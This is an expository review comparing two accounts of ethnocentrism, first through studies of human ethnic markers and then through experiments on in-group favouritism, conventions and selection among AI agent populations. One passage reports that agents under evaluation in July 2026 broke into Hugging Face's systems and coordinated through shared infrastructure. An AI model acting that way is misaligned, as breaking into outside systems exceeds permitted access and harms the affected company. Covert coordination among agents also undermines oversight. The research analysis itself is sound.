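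Trade can also give groups a reason to keep the peace. Ross and Pisor cite Jha's finding that towns that had been medieval trading ports were five times less prone to Hindu–Muslim riots between 1850 and 1950 than other places. Jha attributes the difference to institutions that developed because both groups gained from trade. These towns were more ethnically mixed than others, so diversity alone did not cause the violence.

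Other groups are more clearly separated. Tucker and colleagues cite work by Handley and Mathew on four East African herding peoples, whose cultures differed more between ethnic groups than between sections of the same group. Tucker and colleagues think markers may work differently among these peoples, who cooperate within their groups and compete between them, than among the Masikoro, Mikea and Vezo.

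### Are markers strongest at boundaries?

The coordination model predicts that markers will be more closely tied to conventions near an ethnic boundary than deep inside a group's territory. Ross and Pisor use it to predict that favouritism will also be stronger on a boundary. The inland community they studied lay on a boundary, in a district that was 14% Afrocolombian, 34% Emberá and 52% Mestizo, while the coastal district was 84% Afrocolombian.

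Favouritism was indeed stronger inland, but probably for another reason. Ross and Pisor saw no sign that coordination was harder there, since both groups followed the same rule about helping those in need. The communities also differed in the relative size and power of the groups and in who seemed poor, and two communities are too few to separate these explanations statistically. Taking coins from outsiders is not a coordination problem, so even a clear effect of the boundary would be only indirect evidence for the model.

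The Peruvian study found little effect of language at the Quechua–Aymara boundary, which contradicts the idea that ethnic markers always matter most where groups meet. The finding is still consistent with the model, which requires the groups to follow different conventions as well as live close together.

In Madagascar, markers were less visible at markets than in villages. This also seems to contradict the prediction, but people meet at markets for a few hours, while the model concerns where they live and whom they learn from. People who live near a boundary could have distinctive markers and still dress alike on market day.

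None of these studies directly tested the original prediction, which would require measuring both markers and conventions at several distances from a boundary. The closest evidence on distance comes from Tucker and colleagues' Malagasy photographs, which showed people from 65 to 85 km away so that the villagers viewing them would not know them personally. The villagers could still usually identify each person's ethnic group, so the markers were not just local signs that neighbours had developed to tell one another apart.

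## Populations of AI agents: what each account predicts and what has been measured

AI agents are convenient for testing the two accounts, provided that the models' conditions hold for them. Researchers can give an agent any name, whereas they cannot give a person a new native accent. They can also swap two agents' names without changing anything else, run the same population many times and decide who meets whom.

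Most of the agents below run on a large language model, a system trained on human writing to produce text. That writing contains many examples of people favouring their own group, so an agent could do the same by imitation.

### Markers, conventions and copies among AI agents

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, argue that deployed AI agents will meet the conditions for evolution by natural selection. The agents' behaviour varies because they run on different models with different instructions. Behaviour passes from one model to its successor, or from one agent to another through text. Users and developers favour the agents that do their jobs well. The rest of this comparison is derived from the assumptions of the two models of ethnocentrism.

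| Assumption in the models | Counterpart among AI agents | How well it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Visible marker | Name of the model or developer, style of its messages, a label in its instructions | Names are easy to see and easy to falsify |
| Hidden convention | File format, order of work, way of dividing a task | Holds until agents exchange messages or an operator announces a standard |
| Meeting similar partners | Copies of one model working in one company's system | Varies, since many systems mix models from several developers |
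| Copying marker and behaviour together | Replacing a weak agent with another copy of a stronger one | Holds if the copy keeps the same instructions |
| Offspring settling beside parents | Adding new copies to the system where the old ones work | Depends on the operator |

Style might be harder to fake than a name, but it is a weak signal of model family. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, calculated the probability each model assigned to its peers' messages. The probabilities were only slightly higher for messages from the model's own family than for those from other families.

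Two agents with the same model and the same instructions are, unlike human relatives, near copies of each other, as relatives are on Hammond and Axelrod's grid. But users write many of the instructions, so two agents with the same name may behave very differently.

Near copies sometimes work side by side. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, recount that these agents had separate tasks but used shared infrastructure as a message board, exchanged discoveries and divided the labour. This is an example of clustering but not necessarily of favouritism. To show favouritism, one would have to compare how these agents treated each other with how they treated another developer's agents.

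Who selects the agents also matters. A user who replaces agents one at a time will tend to keep free riders, because they do better than the helpers around them. A developer who keeps or retires a whole family based on its total performance has a reason to keep families whose members help each other.

### Two families with different file formats

Suppose two developers, Cedar and Birch, each supply half the agents in a marketplace. Nine in ten Cedar agents use file format A, and nine in ten Birch agents use format B. An agent can use only one format and cannot see a partner's format in advance. When two agents trade data, each earns 2 if their formats match and 1 if they do not.

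A Cedar agent that uses format A earns an average of 1.9 from trading with a Cedar partner and 1.1 from trading with a Birch partner, so it should pay up to 0.8 to trade within its family. If the marketplace moves everyone to format A, a trade with any partner earns 2, and the agent should no longer pay to choose a partner by family name.

The same agents can also help each other, with one agent spending 1 unit of its computing budget to save its partner 2. Suppose that Cedar agents help only Cedar agents, Birch agents help everyone, and half of each agent's meetings are within its own family. A Cedar agent gains 1 in each meeting with another Cedar agent and 2 in each meeting with a Birch agent, for an average of 1.5. A Birch agent gains 1 within its family and loses 1 outside it, for an average of 0. If users replace weak performers with copies of strong ones, Cedar agents spread, even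 if both families use the same file format, because the format doesn't change these payoffs.

However, a user could tell a Cedar agent to help nobody. It would still receive help because it is a Cedar agent, so it would average 2 and spread in turn. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) describes the same weakness in tag-based cooperation.

Clustering can protect helpers from free riders. Let *r* be the share of an agent's within-family meetings that are with agents running the same instructions. While free riders are rare, a free rider gets 2(1 − *r*) on average from a meeting within the family, and a helper gets 1. Helpers therefore do better if *r* is above one half, which is Hamilton's rule when help gives the recipient twice what the helper gives up.

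| Task | Formats differ and are hidden | Everyone uses one format |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a trading partner | Prefer own family, by up to 0.8 | No preference |
| Costly help, copies scattered (*r* = 0) | Help nobody | Help nobody |
| Costly help, copies together (*r* = 0.6) | Help own family only | Help own family only |

The first row is derived from the coordination account and the other two from the parochial-cooperation account. None of the studies below states these predictions for AI agents.

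### Choosing a rowing partner by colour

Agents that learn by trial and error, without any human text, offer the clearest way to rule out imitation. In *Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents*, Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained such agents in a simulated boat race with the structure of a stag hunt. Six players had to pair up and row across a river to reach apples. A boat moved quickly only if both rowers paddled, but a player who paddled while their partner flailed lost points. Flailing was slow but avoided that risk.

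Each player was purple or teal and wore a badge that identified it throughout the episode. The learners trained with a community of 20 other players, half of whom paddled and half of whom flailed. Colour was unrelated to rowing in some communities, while in others all the purple players paddled and all the teal ones flailed, or the reverse. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues then tested the learners with new partners whose colour was unrelated to how they rowed.

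Their discrimination index is positive when a learner chooses partners more by colour than by behaviour. Random choices usually give a value between −10 and 10, and choosing only by colour gives 28 to 48. These were the average scores:

| Learner has memory | Races per episode | First race | Last race |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 2 | 17.8 | 21.4 |
| No | 8 | 8.7 | 13.2 |
| Yes | 2 | 17.8 | 14.1 |
| Yes | 8 | 6.8 | 4.6 |

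The index rose roughly in proportion to how well colour had predicted rowing during training. Learners from communities where colour did not predict rowing had slightly negative scores in the last race. Colour, an arbitrary marker, therefore mattered because it had predicted rowing, as the coordination account requires.

The learners could have earned more by paying attention to how each partner rowed. In a simplified version of the game, two cooperators earn 3 points each, a cooperator with a defecting partner earns 0, and half of the partners of the preferred colour cooperate. Over eight races, a player who chooses partners only by colour averages 12 points, while one who also leaves partners who defect and stays with those who cooperate averages 21. Even the learners with memory behaved more like the player who uses only colour.

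This is not quite ethnocentrism, though, because a learner in the boat race does better to choose whichever colour paddles, whether or not it is the learner's own. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues trained learners of both colours in every community, so some teal learners were in communities of purple paddlers and teal flailers and had good reason to avoid their own colour.

The learners kept choosing by colour after colour had become useless, which resembles Gil-White's claim that people keep responding to old signs of foreign norms. But they received no further training during the test, so it does not show whether the habit would have lasted if they had kept learning.

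### How conventions form among language models

The coordination account applies only if agents settle on conventions. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied this with populations of 24 language-model agents. In each round, two agents each picked one of ten letters without knowing who their partner was. Both gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they did not. Each agent could see only its own last five meetings.

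With three of the four models tested, the whole population had settled on one letter by about the fifteenth round, and populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. The agents mostly kept their letter after a match and switched after a failure. In one test with two letters, the rates after the first meeting were 99.4% for keeping and 97.3% for switching.

No agent had a marker, so the experiment cannot show favouritism. But it suggests how a model's name could predict its conventions. Populations tended to settle on particular letters, even when individual agents had no preference at the start, and the favoured letters differed between models. If copies of each model worked separately at first, they could enter a shared marketplace with their own convention. The coordination account then predicts that agents will prefer copies of their own model until the mixed population settles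 on a common convention.

Imitation of human text could explain some of the individual preferences, such as agents' overwhelming choice of "A" when offered the whole alphabet. It is a less convincing explanation for a preference that appears only after agents have exchanged arbitrary letters for several rounds, although their training data probably includes descriptions of similar games.

Agreement could also produce trust within a model family. In Caticha and colleagues' theoretical model, agents exchange opinions on yes-or-no questions, and each learns to trust those who agree with it. They found that in 86% of 712 measurements, a language model's trust changed in the direction their equations predicted. If two copies of a model start out with similar opinions, they should come to trust each other more than they trust other models, even if no agent can see a label.

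Caticha and colleagues gave each agent an arbitrary label, A or B, and programmed some agents to perceive more agreement with agents who shared their label and less with those who didn't. Depending on how strong and common this bias was, the population either split into camps unrelated to the labels or developed patterns of trust that matched them. Because the researchers built the bias in, these simulations show how favouritism affects a population but cannot explain where it comes from.

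### When labels make coordination harder

Del Giudice and colleagues added visible markers to a coordination task. They formed groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents from up to five model families, including Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. In one game, Leader Election, each agent voted for a leader in every round and sent its vote and a short message to two peers of its choice. The group succeeded if at least three quarters of its members voted for the same candidate within 20 rounds. The leader's model family did not affect anyone's payoff.

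In some runs agents saw no family names, in some they saw every agent's true family, and in some they saw shuffled names, so that a Gemma agent might appear to everyone, including itself, as a Qwen agent. The researchers then looked for clusters of agents that tended to follow one another's votes. The scores below are near 0 if the clusters are unrelated to the families and 1 if they match exactly. They come from groups of 12 agents, with families of equal size. In the Exclusion game, agents voted on which peer to remove.

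| What agents saw | Clusters compared with | Leader Election | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No names | True families | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| True names | True families | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Shuffled names | Names shown | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| Shuffled names | True families | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The agents therefore clustered by name, not by the underlying model. They also clustered when colours replaced the family names, so companies' reputations cannot explain the result.

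The experiment partly fits the coordination account. Agents sided with those who shared their marker in a game where nobody could give costly help, and the parochial-cooperation account predicts no favouritism in such a game. But in the 2003 model, people use markers because markers help them coordinate, and here the markers made coordination harder. In Leader Election with 12 agents, groups that saw true names took 46% more rounds than groups that saw none, and their success rate was 14% lower. Agents that learn from their payoffs over many games should stop paying attention to the names, but the agents in this experiment had no chance to learn.

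Exclusion may exaggerate the effect. The group won when the number of remaining agents fell to the size of the smallest family. With four families of three, this meant leaving three agents, so once the names were visible, an obvious plan was to keep one family and remove the rest. Leader Election had no such feature, and its clusters were weaker.

Imitation of human text could still explain both results. Shuffling the names rules out the explanation that similar models behave alike, but a model trained on stories of teams and factions could treat any visible label as a sign of group membership. Del Giudice and colleagues report that agents mentioned families in their messages only when they could see labels.

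### Giving that costs the agent something

Several experiments with language models have used Tajfel's allocation task. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) uses a task in which the groups are meaningless. *Truth or Tribe* (2026) instead gives agents personas and counts peers with similar personas as the in-group. Personas make imitation especially hard to rule out, because the agent is asked to behave like a particular kind of person.

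In every such allocation study that Chen (2026) found for *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, giving cost the agent nothing. The parochial-cooperation account is about costly help, so those studies do not test it well. Chen compared free and costly giving directly, using fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models from Anthropic.

Chen gave each agent in a population, typically of eight, one of two arbitrary labels, such as Blue or Gold. In the free version, an agent divided ten points between one insider and one outsider. In the costly version, it could also keep points for itself. Chen measured favouritism as the points given to the insider minus those given to the outsider.

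GPT-4.1 mini favoured insiders by 6.2 points more when it was given only a label than when it was given no labels. When it could keep points for itself, the figure fell to 1.8. All twelve OpenAI models that showed a strong label effect when they couldn't keep points showed a much weaker one when they could, typically about 2 points. Part of the drop is simple arithmetic, because an agent that keeps four of its ten points has only six left to divide unequally. But even as a share of the points given away, the effect for GPT-4.1 mini roughly halved.

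Some favouritism remains in costly giving, as the parochial-cooperation account predicts, but GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 showed almost none in either version.

### Following what the group does

Chen then let the agents play ten rounds of free giving before the costly decision. In eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models, this history increased favouritism by about 3.5 to 8 points. Agents also gave more overall after playing, so the increase partly reflects greater generosity. They favoured even strangers who had the insiders' label but had never interacted with anyone, so they were not only repaying individuals who had helped them.

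To find out what the agents had learned, Chen replaced their real history with invented ones. The table shows favouritism in costly giving after four of these histories. The agents could no longer see the labels, but they could recognise the candidates by name.

| Model | Each group favoured itself | Everyone split evenly | Own group favoured the other | Groups favoured themselves, but this insider was stingy and this outsider generous |
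|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.2 | 0.9 | −5.4 | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

Every model favoured outsiders after its own group had favoured outsiders. Agents with a fixed rule to help insiders should have favoured insiders after all four histories, so this result counts against parochial cooperation as an explanation of these agents' behaviour. It fits the version of the coordination account in which people follow whatever rule their group has, including rules about whom to help.

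Chen concludes that the agents conform to what they have seen their group do. For the stronger models, though, reciprocity explains much of the same pattern, because an insider who favours the other group probably also gave little to the agent itself. GPT-5.6 Terra reacted just as strongly to one stingy insider and one generous outsider as to a whole group that favoured the other side. Its behaviour toward strangers with a familiar label is better evidence that it had learned something about the group.

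When Chen's script moved agents to a new group, 14 of the 15 OpenAI models favoured strangers with the new label over strangers with the old one. In the parochial-cooperation model, by contrast, agents keep their inherited colour for life.

In another test, two members of an agent's own group repeatedly mistreated it. GPT-5.6 Terra's later favouritism towards its group was 2.3 points if nothing further happened, 6.1 after the culprits apologised, 6.9 after they returned the points and 9.3 after the rest of the group publicly reprimanded them. This fits McElreath and colleagues' view that people help their group because the group enforces a rule of helping. Mistreatment by the other group did not consistently change favouritism, so the test gave no general sign that an external threat made agents more loyal.

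Chen argues that imitation of human studies cannot explain the reversal, because an agent reciting the usual findings about minimal groups would not favour outsiders. That is a good argument against recitation, but an agent could still have learned to follow local customs or return favours from the many examples of both in human text.

The results also depend on how Chen worded the task. When Chen rewrote the task in plain prose, the effect of history on GPT-4.1 mini disappeared. The effect remained under all four wordings for only nine of the fifteen OpenAI models.

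The preference for labelled strangers resembles bounded generalised reciprocity, since agents treat new insiders better after seeing insiders help one another. To test that theory, Chen would also have to hide the agent's group from the recipient, as Jin and Yamagishi did with people.

### Playing against one's own name

A model's own name is a natural marker for testing favouritism between copies. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had pairs of models play 20 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, each model received 10 points and could contribute any number of them to a common pool. The researchers multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally. Each contributed point returned 0.8 to each player, so the contributor lost 0.2 and the partner gained 0.8.

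The researchers told each model that it was playing another AI agent in one condition and, falsely, that it was playing itself in the other. GPT-4o actually played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 played Qwen3, so what a model was told about its partner did not predict the partner's behaviour. The table shows how much more each model contributed per round when it thought it was playing itself. Within each column, both players had the same instructions, which either told them to value the common good, told them to maximise their own points, or gave only the rules.

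| Model | Common good | Rules only | Own points | Common good, reworded | Rules only, reworded | Own points, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +0.5 | +3.0 | −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +0.5 | +3.3 | −0.3 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 | −1.1 | +0.2 | +2.0 | +0.4 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 | −2.8 | +0.1 | +2.6 | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.6 |

The figures above agree with the paper's table and another passage, but one sentence in the paper gives the opposite direction for the models told to maximise their own points.

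Whether contributions rose or fell depended on the instructions, whereas a general preference for copies of oneself should have raised them in every column. The effects mostly shrank when the researchers reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the rules every round and stopped asking the models to explain their reasoning.

Even a consistent increase would have been hard to interpret. If two exact copies always make the same choice, each earns 16 points per round when both contribute everything and 10 when both contribute nothing. An agent could therefore contribute because it expects its copy to do the same, without any special concern for the copy's welfare. This reasoning is disputed, since one agent's choice does not cause the other's. Human strangers are never so alike, so the possibility barely arises with them.

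A shared marker also has a small effect on whose answers agents accept. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models gave in to a majority 13.3% of the time when they knew nothing about its members and 16.7% when its members were from their own group. This increase is much smaller than the one the paper cites for people, from 32% to 58%. Arbitrary groups and groups based on model family both raised the rate to 16.4%, but only the result for arbitrary groups was statistically significant. The paper therefore gives no evidence that sharing a model family matters more than sharing a meaningless label.

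Accepting a wrong answer from one's group is neither a sacrifice to help others nor coordination on a convention. Models could also have learned this habit from human text, in which people often side with their group.

### Selection over generations

None of these language-model experiments let favouritism evolve, which would require successful agents to pass on both their behaviour and their marker. Vallinder and Hughes built part of such a process. Twelve agents played a game in which a donor could give up any amount and the recipient received twice that amount. Donors could see what the recipient had given its previous partner. No two agents met more than once, so an agent could not repay the one that had helped it.

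After each generation, the six agents with the most resources survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own. Over ten generations, average resources grew among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, did not grow reliably among Gemini 1.5 Flash agents, and fell slightly among GPT-4o agents.

The outcome also depended on how much the first generation gave. On average, it gave away 50% to 54% of its resources in the three Claude runs where cooperation took off, and 44% and 47% in the two where cooperation did not.

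Selection may not have caused these changes. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. A model that edits strategies towards generosity could produce more cooperation even if survivors were chosen at random. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) addresses this problem in a different setting by adding a neutral condition for comparison. It also withholds the rules of the market from agents so that they cannot plan around them. In the donor game, agents knew that the best-performing half would survive, and they could have drawn on human writing about reciprocity to design their strategies.

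In each population Vallinder and Hughes studied, all agents used the same model and none had a group marker. They suggest dividing agents into subsets whose members often meet each other and rarely meet outsiders, but leave this for later work.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies tests the two accounts against each other. Del Giudice and colleagues used markers in coordination games but not in costly giving. Chen used them in costly giving but gave agents no convention on which to coordinate. Vallinder and Hughes used selection but no markers.

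The missing condition is one in which all agents share a convention and everything else stays the same. An experimenter could adapt the badge experiment described earlier by mixing several model families and shuffling their names. Each agent would choose a partner for trading files and, separately, divide points that it could also keep. The experimenter would tell half of the populations that everyone uses the same file format, which should remove favouritism from the choice of trading partner but not from the division of points. Because agents copy what they see their group do, the experimenter would need to hide any record of past giving.

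This would show which kind of favouritism agents have now, but not whether selection can produce it. Testing that would require new agents to inherit both a label and a strategy from a survivor. In some populations, agents descended from the same survivor would work together, and in others, agents would meet partners at random. If the parochial-cooperation account is right, favouritism in costly giving should grow over generations mainly where agents with the same ancestor stay together. A control in which survivors are picked at random would show how much of the growth comes from the way models rewrite strategies. Repeating the experiment with agents that learn by trial and error, like those in the boat race, would rule out imitation of human text as the cause.
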